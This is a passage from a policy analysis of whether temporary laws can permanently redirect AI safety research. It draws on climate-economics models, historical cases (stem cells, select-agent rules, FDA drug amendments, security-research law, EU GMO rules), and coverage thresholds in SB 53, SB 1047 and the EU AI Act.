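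They also find that taxing the use of the dirty input is an expensive way to redirect research. In one version of their example, the initial carbon tax would have to be 40 times higher without a research subsidy than with one. A legislature that wants different AI research might likewise do better to fund it than to rely on restricting how companies use risky systems.

### Evidence from car makers

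Inventors seem to respond to prices as the model predicts. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, which found that innovation made air conditioners cheaper to buy while energy prices were stable and more energy-efficient after oil prices rose.

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, tested the theory on the car industry with patent data from 80 countries. They classified patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on internal combustion engines as dirty. To focus on valuable inventions, they used only those patented in Europe, Japan and the United States. This left 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty inventions from 1978 to 2005, by 2,427 companies and 996 individuals.

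Fuel taxes differ between countries, and car makers depend on different markets, so a rise in American fuel tax matters most to companies that sell many cars there. Aghion and colleagues used each company's past patent filings to estimate how much each market mattered to it, and from that calculated a fuel price specific to the company. They then estimated how the number of clean patents a company filed in a year depended on its fuel price the year before, its own stocks of clean and dirty patents, and the patents of others in the countries where its inventors worked. They did the same for dirty patents.

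Companies that faced higher fuel prices produced more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones. Companies with a history of clean inventions later produced more of them, and the same was true of dirty inventions. A company's inventors were more likely to work on clean technology if they lived in countries where other companies were doing so.

These results support two important parts of the theory, that inventors follow incentives and that past work in a field encourages more work there. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, also find ample evidence from other research that innovation responds to energy prices. But the car study does not track what inventors do after a government withdraws a temporary incentive, so the claim that they would stay in the field still rests on the model.

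Other economists have questioned how easily researchers can move. The original model lets them all switch fields within one period, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at five years. *Can adjustment costs in research derail the transition to green growth?* (Nowzohour, 2021) made newcomers to the clean field less likely to succeed at first, especially when many arrive at once. The switch then took about 15 years. A policy just strong enough in the original model failed completely, because scientists no longer found it worthwhile to move. The government needed a much larger subsidy and carbon tax at the start, but did not have to keep them in place for much longer than before. In the illustration for AI, a subsidy at the threshold of 2.5 would probably fail for the same reason.

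Nowzohour also reviews work in which different assumptions from the original ones lead to a different best policy. Mattauch, Creutzig and Edenhofer (2015), for example, assume that technologies improve through production and use instead of separate research, and find that policy has to be permanent. This could matter for AI because developers learn a great deal from deploying their systems.

AI researchers may switch topics faster than engineers in other industries. *Whose Safety?* (2026) tracks the topics of AI safety papers. Work on interpretability and understanding, which tries to explain how models work internally, fell from 56 percent of these papers in 2020 to 33 percent in 2025. Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18 to 60 percent, as companies deployed chatbots and researchers turned to large language models. The shares are rough because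 some years have fewer than 50 papers. It is also unclear how much of the shift came from researchers changing direction and how much from new researchers joining the growing topics, and all of it was within safety research.

### Whether safety and capability research are substitutes

The illustration was based on two rival ways of building a system for the same job. Debates about AI policy more often contrast safety research with capability research, and those two may relate to each other quite differently.

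*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that people often view investments in safety and capabilities as substitutes. Safety work takes computing power and time that a developer could otherwise use to move faster, a burden often called the "alignment tax". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that fierce competition encourages companies to put most of their human and AI labour into capabilities.

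These are good reasons to think that the two fields compete for resources, but in the climate model, clean and dirty research compete for the same scientists whatever the value of ε. ε depends on whether customers can use one field's product in place of the other's. A hospital might choose an AI system whose reasoning its staff can check over a more powerful one whose reasoning they cannot, but it could not use a safety evaluation to read its scans. Rival designs can therefore be close substitutes, but safety and capability research as a whole probably are not.

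Safety and capability research may instead be complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment difficulties could hold back capability development, because people cannot make good use of systems they cannot control. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives a commercial reason. Businesses that build on a model bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so its developer can charge them more for a safer one. Safety research also uses the products of capability research. *Against racing to AGI* points out that each generation of AI systems can help with safety work, but that doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have to use each one.

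With complements, ε is below 1 and a lead no longer reinforces itself, because the scarcer input becomes so valuable that research on it pays more. If ε were 0.5 and the other numbers in the illustration stayed the same, the field with half the productivity would pay about 26 percent more than the other. Researchers would move into it until it caught up, and then both fields would grow at the same rate. A temporary subsidy would speed this up but would not change how researchers eventually split between the fields.

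In the climate model, this means the economy cannot grow unless dirty production grows too, so only an end to growth can prevent disaster. That conclusion does not carry over directly to AI, because safety research can make a capable system less dangerous, while clean energy does not make a coal plant cleaner.

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider research that reduces the pollution from existing machines instead of replacing them. This is probably the closest match to most current safety research, since most safety papers by 2025 were about attacking or constraining models, according to *Whose Safety?*. In this version of the climate model, subsidies can still prevent disaster, but they have to be permanent, and they slow growth by drawing researchers away from work that raises productivity. Better pollution control makes dirty machines less harmful without making them less profitable,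 so scientists have no reason to keep working on it once the subsidy ends.

The market will probably pay for only some of this work. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions and does not embarrass them. They have much less reason to pay for a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. Similarly, in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, no private researcher works on technologies that would lower the global rate of pollution or help the environment recover, because everyone benefits from them whether or not they pay. Research on catastrophic risk could therefore remain underfunded even if safety and capability are complements in the commercial market.

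Whether developers adopt a safety method also depends on how much it reduces performance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested a method that adds synthetic data to a model's ordinary training material. The method improved the model's alignment with only a marginal effect on its general capabilities. The paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt such methods when they are simple and do little damage to performance. A temporary law that funded this work could have a lasting effect even without changing where researchers go, because developers would have little reason to abandon a simple method that already worked and barely affected performance.

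A temporary law's effect could become permanent if researchers follow the better-paid work and fields build on their own past successes. None of four recent economic models of AI safety combines these two features, so they cannot show whether a temporary law would permanently redirect research. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, whatever they do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) holds the division of research constant. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) treats a law as a minimum level of safety investment, and in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a regulator chooses how a lab divides its computing power.

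The same uncertainty applies to how far one government's law could reach. In a working-paper version of the climate model, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2009) added a second country and found that regulation in just one country might prevent a global disaster if clean and dirty inputs were close substitutes. California or the European Union could have a similar influence if their rules led to safer designs that developers elsewhere preferred to use. But frontier developers keep many of their methods secret, and foreign companies would have no reason to copy safety work that only added to their costs.

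Legislators can also make safety research more productive instead of better paid. *Position* (2025) proposes that frontier developers release a small open model alongside each large one, so that outside researchers can develop safety methods on the small model and transfer them to the large one. In the formula, this would raise η, the probability of success. If safety and capability research are complements, it would also speed up capability research, because the two grow at the same rate in the long run and that rate rises when either becomes more productive. *Position* presents faster progress as a benefit of its proposal, but a legislator who wanted to give safety research time to catch up might see it as a drawback.

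## What past laws did to research in other fields

Economic models can show how a temporary law might permanently redirect research, but not how often this happens. Governments have restricted or reshaped research in several other fields, and the results depended heavily on the means by which each law affected researchers. The best evidence comes from American embryonic stem cell research, because a policy change affected that young field but not a similar one.

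### Limits on public money for stem cell research

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. In 1998, James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin was the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells. It used money from a biotechnology company because Congress had barred federal funding for research that created or destroyed human embryos.

In August 2001, President George W. Bush announced a compromise that let federal grants pay for research on existing cell lines, which are colonies of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory, but not on new ones. Scientists could still use private, state or local money for new lines, but those who also had federal grants had to keep the two kinds of work in separate laboratories. Few of the approved lines were useful for developing treatments, because mouse cells had contaminated most of them.

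*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the policy's effect by counting how many papers cited 16 important earlier papers on human embryonic stem cells each year up to 2007, with American and foreign authors counted separately. American science was losing ground to other countries in many fields, so a fall in the American share alone would be weak evidence that the policy was responsible. The study therefore made the same count for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that the policy did not affect. American researchers had pioneered that technique in the same year.

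Suppose American and foreign scientists each cited the stem cell papers 100 times a year before the policy, and that afterwards the Americans cited them 120 times a year and the foreign scientists 200 times. American output would have fallen from equal to foreign output to 60 percent of it. If the two groups had cited the RNA interference papers equally often both before and after the policy, the estimated effect of the policy would be a 40 percent loss in American output.

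The actual estimates were close to this. American output was about 51 percent below the expected level in 2001, 59 percent below in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent below from 2004 to 2007. Furman and colleagues put the overall shortfall at 35 to 40 percent. By 2007 they could no longer find a statistically significant gap. Output recovered before President Obama lifted the policy in March 2009.

Some scientists recovered much better than others. Output at the 25 leading American research universities fell by about 33 percent on average and returned almost to the expected level after 2003. At other American institutions it fell by 46 percent and recovered only partly. Leading universities found it easier to raise private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Other scientists worked with partners in countries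 with looser rules, and the number of papers with both American and foreign authors fell only in 2001. State funding came too late to start the recovery, because New Jersey, the first state to award research grants, did not do so until December 2005.

The large fall in 2001 probably had little to do with the policy's terms, because Bush announced them in August and scientists in this field usually needed six months to a year to turn a project into a publication. A more likely cause is the uncertainty that followed the 2000 election, when the new administration froze grant applications while it decided what to do. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of uncertainty from that of the policy. A long debate over a possible law might therefore discourage research even if the law that passes is mild.

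The estimates also depend on which field is used for comparison. When Furman and colleagues used research on adult and animal stem cells instead of RNA interference, they found a significant American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. They consider this a poor comparison because laboratories could easily switch between types of stem cell. But if American scientists had switched to adult and animal cells, the gap should have looked larger. The result suggests that American stem cell research slowed more generally, either because the policy affected the whole area or for some unrelated reason.

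The stem cell policy did not permanently shift research in the way the climate model describes. Human embryonic stem cells remained an exciting subject and other funders were willing to pay, so scientists had good reasons to stay. The policy had a more lasting effect on who did the work.

### Security rules for dangerous pathogens

After someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress tightened the rules for "select agents", the pathogens and toxins best suited for use as weapons. The PATRIOT Act of 2001 made it a crime to possess such material without a legitimate purpose and, according to a National Academies report, barred certain "restricted persons" from handling listed agents. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 added further controls. Laboratories had to document in detail how they stored, moved and used the agents. Meanwhile, the government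 greatly increased funding for the research.

Some scientists feared that the rules would hold back work on vaccines and treatments. *Pathogen Security* cites a warning from Casadevall and Relman that the rules might leave society more vulnerable to biological threats. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) tested such fears by comparing publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. It also tracked research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the select agent rules did not cover.

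Most of the expected damage did not occur. The numbers of papers and researchers rose, and new researchers entered the field at a higher rate. More organizations worked together, and CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports no mass departure of American scientists. The field also did not come under the control of a few well-equipped institutions. However, individual researchers came and went more often than before, a change that Dias and colleagues did not find for *Klebsiella*.

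The biggest change was in cost. Before 2002, $1 million of American funding produced an average of 17 papers on anthrax, and afterwards it produced 3, according to Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. For Ebola, the number fell from 14 to 6, according to Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*. The average cost of a paper therefore rose from about $59,000 to $333,000 for anthrax, and from about $71,000 to $167,000 for Ebola.

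Researchers' accounts explain part of the increase. Some told Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, that paperwork had doubled the time their projects took and that they were spending research money on guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, told Grant that in 1998 she had needed about a month to get clearance for the highest-security laboratory. By 2010, new staff needed six to nine months to start training in a lower-security one. But the laws probably do not account for the whole rise in cost, because a sudden increase in funding can also reduce the number of papers per dollar. New laboratories take years to build, and the best projects may already have money.

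Casman told Grant that the laws had inhibited collaboration between American and foreign authors. In the published analysis, such collaboration grew in Ebola research, but it shrank in anthrax research only when the work did not involve live, virulent bacteria. That is surprising, because the strictest rules covered the live bacteria. Scientists may have become cautious about anything connected with anthrax, including work that the law hardly restricted.

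The threat of prosecution may have added to this caution. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut who kept anthrax samples he should have destroyed. He faced prison and heavy fines, and ended up with a record that could have kept him from a military career.

About a decade after the original laws, the government adjusted the rules to the degree of danger. The Scientist's *Newly blacklisted pathogens* reports that the government placed 11 pathogens, including anthrax and Ebola, in a new top tier with stricter security and removed some requirements for the others. By then, researchers working on the less dangerous agents had spent years following rules that officials decided were unnecessary for them.

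### Proof that drugs work

American drug law shows how a rule can look different depending on what people measure. Before 1962, a company that wanted to sell a new drug had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only that the drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to object. The 1962 amendments also required companies to prove that their drugs worked, removed the time limit, and gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people.

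Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. A new chemical entity is a drug whose active chemical has not been on the market before, so the count leaves out new combinations of old drugs. To find out how many would have appeared without the law, he used this equation:

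n = a + bX + cP − kN

Here n is the number of new chemical entities in a year and N is the number that companies had already introduced since 1945. X measures prescriptions sold and P measures spending on doctors, both about two years earlier, when companies would have been deciding what to develop. The other letters are constants, which he estimated from data for 1948 to 1962. In the equation, companies have a target number of drugs that rises with the size of the market. His estimate of k, 0.67, means they closed about two-thirds of the gap to that target each year.

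For the years after 1962, Peltzman's equation predicted 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall to the amendments. A comparison with Britain, which did not pass the same law, provides some support for this conclusion. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but 48% fewer from 1966 to 1971.

A fall in new drugs could still be good for patients if the missing ones did not work. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of their new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned the truth. He compared how demand for new drugs changed over time before and after the 1962 law, and concluded that patients had lost far more from missing useful drugs than they had saved by avoiding useless ones. He estimated the net loss as equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on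 drug purchases. His calculation left out the law's effects on safety.

His estimate of the fall relies on only 15 years of data. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, and his equation predicted that it would recover to 41. The later average of 16.1 is about 61 percent below that prediction, but about 40 percent below the earlier low of 27. The law probably did reduce the number of new drugs, but the size of the reduction depends on whether the number would have recovered without the law.

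The law also changed which drugs companies worked on. After 1962, important new drugs entered markets that were, on average, almost twice as large as before, measured by their share of all prescriptions. Testing a drug with few users costs about as much as testing one with many, so a testing requirement makes small markets less attractive. Smaller American companies also began to drop out of drug discovery.

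The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives a more favourable history of the FDA in *Reputation and Power* (2010). In a review for Asterisk, a former FDA employee explains the book's idea of "conceptual power", the agency's ability to define the terms that scientists and companies use. The statute required "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, based on "adequate and well-controlled" studies. The FDA refined this broad requirement over the following decades, and divided human testing into phases that became standard. Greene and Podolsky (2012) also credit the amendments with laying the groundwork for this system.

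In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign patients to a treatment or a comparison group by chance, so that other differences between patients do not distort the result. The FDA did not invent the method, and some drug companies were using it before 1962. But once the agency required good evidence, every company that wanted to sell a new drug needed people who could design and analyse trials. Companies built departments to meet the agency's requirements, and a growing number of countries copied its approach. More than sixty years later, the controlled trial is still the standard test of a new drug.

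Peltzman counted drugs over eight years and estimated their value to patients at the time, so he could not have counted the benefit of decades of better evidence about which treatments work. Carpenter's history shows how the FDA changed scientific practice, but companies had already begun to adopt trials, and the history does not show how much of the change would have happened anyway. The law may well have deprived patients of useful drugs in the 1960s and still have improved medicine over the following decades.

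The FDA also became more flexible after AIDS and cancer patients campaigned in the 1980s for faster access to experimental drugs. In some cases, it began to accept fewer trials or quicker measures of success. The reviewer in Asterisk says that Americans waited longer than Europeans for new drugs in the 1970s but no longer do, and credits much of this change to the extra staff the agency hired with fees from companies.

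### Legal threats against security researchers

Two American laws can make it risky to look for flaws in other people's software. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which the government used to prosecute Robert Morris for his 1988 program, forbids access to a computer without authorization. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing the technical locks that protect copyrighted works, which include most software. Congress wrote in exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but they were narrow. Testers, for example, needed authorization from the computer's owner or operator.

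In 2000, a music industry group invited the public to try to defeat its copy protection. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and several colleagues succeeded. They withdrew their paper from a conference in April 2001 after the industry warned that publishing it could bring legal action. They presented it four months later, after the industry said it would not sue.

In July 2001, federal agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who had come to Las Vegas to speak at a conference, over software his employer sold for removing restrictions from electronic books. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against him, and a jury acquitted the employer. But soon after the arrest, the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he would not publish a flaw he had found in a system for protecting digital video, because he feared prosecution in the United States.

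These cases show that a threat can stop or delay particular papers, even when the authorities never win in court. We can't tell from them how much research people avoided altogether, which would be much harder to count than citations to a set of stem cell papers. The field also grew considerably in the same period, partly because companies began paying outsiders to report flaws.

Researchers won protection from Section 1201 slowly, through exemptions that the Librarian of Congress can grant every three years. The Librarian allowed some narrow kinds of security research in 2006 and 2010, then granted a broader exemption in 2015 for consumer devices, cars and certain medical devices, though most of it took effect only a year later. In 2018 the Librarian removed the limits on types of device. The exemption lets researchers bypass a lock but still does not let them distribute tools for doing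 so, and it lapses unless the Librarian renews it.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2021, and in 2022, 36 years after the law passed, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue researchers, and a later administration could withdraw the policy. Researchers also waited 17 years for a broad exemption from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Outsiders who test AI models now face similar questions about legal protection.

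### European rules on genetically modified crops

In the European Union, anyone who wants to grow a genetically modified crop outdoors needs permission, even for a small research trial. Under a 2001 directive, which replaced one from 1990, researchers must submit a risk assessment to a national authority and wait for its consent. Governments must also publish the location of trials, which has helped opponents who wanted to destroy them. Between 1998 and 2004, the EU approved no new genetically modified crops for sale because several member states blocked them.

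Applications for field trials of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in Europe fell by about three-quarters in the years after 1998. A 2003 survey for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that roughly three in five of the companies that responded had cancelled GMO research projects in the previous four years. Some work also left Europe. In 2012, the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina and stop developing genetically modified crops meant only for European farmers.

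The law was only one cause. European consumers had turned against these crops by the late 1990s, and companies had little reason to pay for trials of crops they did not expect to sell. BASF blamed a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians. The fall in trials also began before the 2001 directive. No comparison like the one with RNA interference separates the effect of the rules from that of public opinion, and each probably strengthened the other.

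In 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the directive's legal definition covered plants made with newer gene-editing methods, which did not exist when the directive was written. A breeder who changed a few letters of a plant's DNA therefore needed the same permission as one who inserted a gene from another species. Breeders who used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations remained exempt, because those methods had a long safety record.

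The European Commission proposed looser rules for gene-edited plants in 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. The agreement would exempt plants from most of the rules for genetically modified organisms if they have a limited number of edits that conventional breeding could also have produced. It came more than seven years after the court ruling, although scientists had widely criticized the ruling from the start.

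### How the laws reached researchers

These laws affected research in different ways, several of which also appear in frontier AI laws and bills.

| How the law acted | Examples | Effect on research | Closest provision for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted public money | Stem cells | Large fall, then recovery by 2007, strongest at leading universities | None in the enacted state laws |
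| Raised fixed costs | Pathogens, drugs | More expensive papers; fewer new drugs, aimed at larger markets | Annual audits and licensed verification in the FRONTIER Act |
| Created demand for a skill | Drugs | Controlled trials became standard and remained so | Compulsory audits in Illinois |
| Threatened prosecution or lawsuits | Computer security, pathogens | Some researchers withheld findings; protection came slowly | Existing computer-misuse and copyright law, when outsiders test models |
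| Required permission first | Genetically modified crops | Fewer field trials; some companies moved work abroad | The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |

Researchers recovered fastest when they had a legal way around the restriction. Stem cell scientists could look for private donors or foreign partners. Plant scientists whose government refused permission for a field trial had to keep their work in a greenhouse or move it to another country, because private money could not replace the permission.

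Pathogen research grew despite its paperwork because the government paid for the increase. Drug companies, however, had to recover the fixed cost of trials from sales, so they favoured larger markets. A frontier AI law that required expensive tests without funding them might likewise make developers less willing to release specialized models with few customers.

The longest-lasting effect that people widely regard as useful came from demand for a skill. Companies trained specialists in clinical trials, other countries adopted similar requirements, and the method proved valuable in its own right. This resembles the climate model, in which a field that gets far enough ahead keeps attracting researchers. But the FDA never withdrew its requirement for trials, so we can't tell whether companies would have kept running them without it.

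The threat of prosecution can discourage research at very little expense to the government. A few warnings and arrests changed some researchers' behaviour, and vague wording made the problem worse because people could not tell in advance what was legal. Most penalties in the American frontier AI laws fall on companies, so an individual researcher has less to fear from them than a scientist who kept anthrax samples had to fear from the PATRIOT Act.

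### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments fund much of biology research, but companies fund most frontier AI research. A rule like the stem cell policy would barely affect the training of the largest models, because their developers do not depend on federal grants, but it could do far more damage to academic safety research. Harvard's stem cell institute replaced federal money with about $50 million from donors. The FRONTIER Act would classify a company as a large frontier developer once its development spending reached $1 billion over three years, which is twenty times as much. A university that lost access to frontier models could not build its own with donations the size of Harvard's.

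Private funding also changes how much fixed costs slow research. Under the pathogen rules, laboratories spent money on compliance that they would otherwise have spent on experiments. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can hire compliance staff without cutting its research, so similar paperwork would probably slow it much less. The paperwork might slow it more if its few safety researchers had to do the work themselves, since the company could not quickly hire more of them.

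AI also moves much faster than these fields did. American stem cell research took about six years to recover, and security researchers waited 17 years for a broad exemption. Frontier developers can release several generations of models in three years, so even a short interruption could make safety researchers miss the period when their work on a particular kind of model would have been most useful. But a rule tied to a particular technique may also stop mattering sooner, as developers move on to another.

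The drug amendments worked as well as they did partly because scientists already knew how to run randomized trials, which directly measure whether patients get better. AI evaluators have no comparably reliable way to establish that a model will not cause a catastrophe. If a legislature requires today's evaluations, it will create demand for people who can run them, but those people may become skilled at tests that turn out to predict danger poorly.

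The effects of a frontier AI law will also be harder to measure. Furman and colleagues could follow stem cell research because scientists published their results and cited the work they built on. Frontier developers keep many of their methods secret, so a fall in published papers would not show whether a company had stopped the research or only stopped publishing it. To measure its law's effects, a legislature would have to start collecting information on research inside the companies before the law came into force.

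## How coverage rules affect academic and open-weight research

Most AI researchers will never have to publish a frontier AI framework or report an incident, because no frontier AI law covers their models. Coverage rules still affect them indirectly. A company's legal duties influence which models it releases for others to study, and a start-up or university that modifies a released model needs to know whether doing so creates legal duties of its own.

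### What each kind of boundary rewards

A compute threshold gives developers just above it a reason to train slightly less. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that companies may also exploit disputes over how to count operations. Developers far below the threshold have no reason to change anything, and the cost of reaching it helps show which developers those are. If a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second rents for $2 an hour, reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations costs about $56 million. Reaching the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵ costs about $5.6 million, and reaching its lowest, 10²³, costs about $56,000. Real projects cost more, because chips rarely run at full speed and researchers also pay for failed experiments. Even so, many university groups could afford to reach the EU's lowest threshold, while hardly any could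 afford to reach California's.

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, paired its compute test with a training cost test of $100 million. A cost test partly adjusts to falling computing prices. At the price above, a model would have needed about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations to reach $100 million, and at half that price it would have needed twice as many. SB 53 has no cost test, so its lighter duties will reach smaller organizations as computing gets cheaper. The weakness of a cost test is that developers pay different prices and can understate them. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 1047 dealt with this by using the average market price of cloud computing when training began.

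Revenue thresholds probably distort research less, since few companies would turn away customers to avoid paperwork. Legislators first set SB 53's revenue threshold at $100 million, to avoid overburdening small start-ups, and later raised it to $500 million, according to California Assembly staff. The threshold applies to all revenue, including that of affiliates, so a small lab controlled by a large company gets no relief. SB 53's definitions also make no exception for universities. A private university with a large hospital can take in well over $500 million a year, so it would have the same duties as OpenAI if it ever trained a model above the compute threshold.

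Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market. California's closest equivalent is narrower. In AGORA's copy of the statute, giving a model to an outside party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deploying it. A company can therefore let evaluators test an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report.

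The EU research exemption is safest for a model that is never released. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists downloads among the ways of placing a model on the market, so a university that publishes its weights may lose the exemption. It could still use a separate exemption for open-source models, which removes the duties to write technical documentation and appoint an EU representative, but it would need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that when several institutions build a model together, the coordinator usually counts as the provider. This gives a university a reason to join such a project without leading it.

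The open-source exemption also affects how a lab shares its model. A lab loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that it can also lose it by collecting users' personal data, unless it does so strictly for security. A lab could therefore lose the exemption by registering users to study how they use its model, but would keep it if it let anyone download the model anonymously. The exemption does not apply to models in the EU's stricter "systemic risk" tier, which normally begins at 10²⁵ operations.

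### A university lab, a start-up and a large developer

This hypothetical case compares the two sets of rules. A university lab trains a model with 2 × 10²³ operations, for about $110,000 at the price above, and publishes the weights under a free licence. A start-up with $20 million in revenue downloads a different open-weight model, originally trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The start-up fine-tunes it with another 10²⁴ operations, for about $560,000, and sells the result in California and Europe. A large developer with $10 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

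| | SB 53 | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| University lab | No duties | Copyright policy and training-data summary, unless the research exemption applies |
| Start-up | Unclear: either no duties, or transparency and incident reports | No duties as a model provider |
| Large developer | Published framework, transparency reports with risk assessments, summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | All general duties, plus evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |

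The start-up is the difficult case in California. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) writes that the statute seems to count the original training run along with the fine-tuning. The start-up's total would then be 1.21 × 10²⁶ operations, which would make it a frontier developer. Curl points out that under this reading, Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models, could also be covered if it fine-tuned a large enough one for customer service. Airbnb might not know it was covered, because Alibaba did not disclose how much computation it used to train Qwen.

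Another part of the statute supports the opposite reading. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the start-up itself used only a hundredth of the threshold. But that reading would let a company build a near-frontier product on someone else's weights without any duties under SB 53. As a compromise, Curl proposes counting all the computation but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. While the question remains open, a cautious start-up has a reason to choose a weaker base model that is clearly below the threshold.

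The EU's rule is more precise. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the start-up, that threshold would be 4 × 10²⁵ operations, 40 times what it used. According to Freshfields, if the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

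The start-up is below that figure too. If it had used 4 × 10²⁴ operations, it would have had no provider duties as long as the original developer had published the model's training computation. Otherwise, the start-up would have become a provider and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, would have had to meet all the systemic-risk duties. Publishing training computation can therefore spare people who build on open-weight models a good deal of legal risk.

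For models without systemic risk, the fallback threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, which costs about $19,000 at the assumed price. An academic group could easily exceed that while modifying a model of unknown size. The consequences would be mild, because the group would have to document only its own changes and additional data.

### The dispute over SB 1047

The argument that frontier AI laws would damage open research became prominent in 2024. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, said that SB 1047 would "shackle open-source development". As Kohler (2024) summarizes in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, Li argued that people would hesitate to build on a model that might stop working, since the bill required developers to be able to shut their models down. She expected academic and public-sector research to suffer most, because it depends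 on models that others release.

Other researchers worried about legal liability. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a collection of opponents' statements, includes a letter in which 43 California academics and 27 others called the bill's methods scientifically unfounded. It also quotes the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, who feared that researchers would feel unsafe trying ideas and that AI research would leave California.

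The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that amendments had protected both groups. The shutdown duty in the final bill applied only to models "controlled by the developer". A university that had downloaded a model's weights would have controlled its own copy, so the original developer would not have needed a way to shut it down. That largely answers Li's point about shutdown. Hardly any academic project would have reached the bill's $100 million cost threshold, so the direct threat to universities was small.

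Wiener also pointed to a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, but this addresses only half of the concern about liability. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that anyone who spent at least $10 million fine-tuning a model would have been responsible for the result. Below that amount, the original developer would have remained responsible. The threshold therefore left more of the risk with the companies that released models, which protected academics who modified them. Raising it would have helped the academics but exposed the companies to more liability.

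A company in that position could have reduced its risk by keeping its weights secret, and academics would then have lost the model altogether. This is the most plausible way SB 1047 could have harmed open research. How often it would have happened depends on what courts would have expected companies to do before releasing weights under the bill's "reasonable care" standard. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who supported the bill, argued that open models can pose a real risk of irreversible harm. From that point of view, the bill was partly meant to discourage some releases. Because the bill was vetoed, nobody could see whether companies would have withheld only dangerous models or harmless ones as well.

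SB 53 gives companies much less reason to withhold weights. It does not require a shutdown capability, and the security practices a large developer must describe in its framework cover only unreleased weights. *More on SB 53*, a critical commentary, asks whether a developer would have to update its transparency report when someone else modifies its model. The enacted text probably does not require this, because it ties the report to the developer's own decision to deploy a model. A developer might have to report a serious incident involving a modified copy, but only after discovering the incident.

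### Why training compute became a weaker proxy

Compute thresholds made sense when developers improved their models mainly through larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which roughly predict how a model's performance improves with more data and computation. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this reliance on pretraining let regulators estimate a model's abilities before training finished and concentrate on the few companies able to afford the largest runs.

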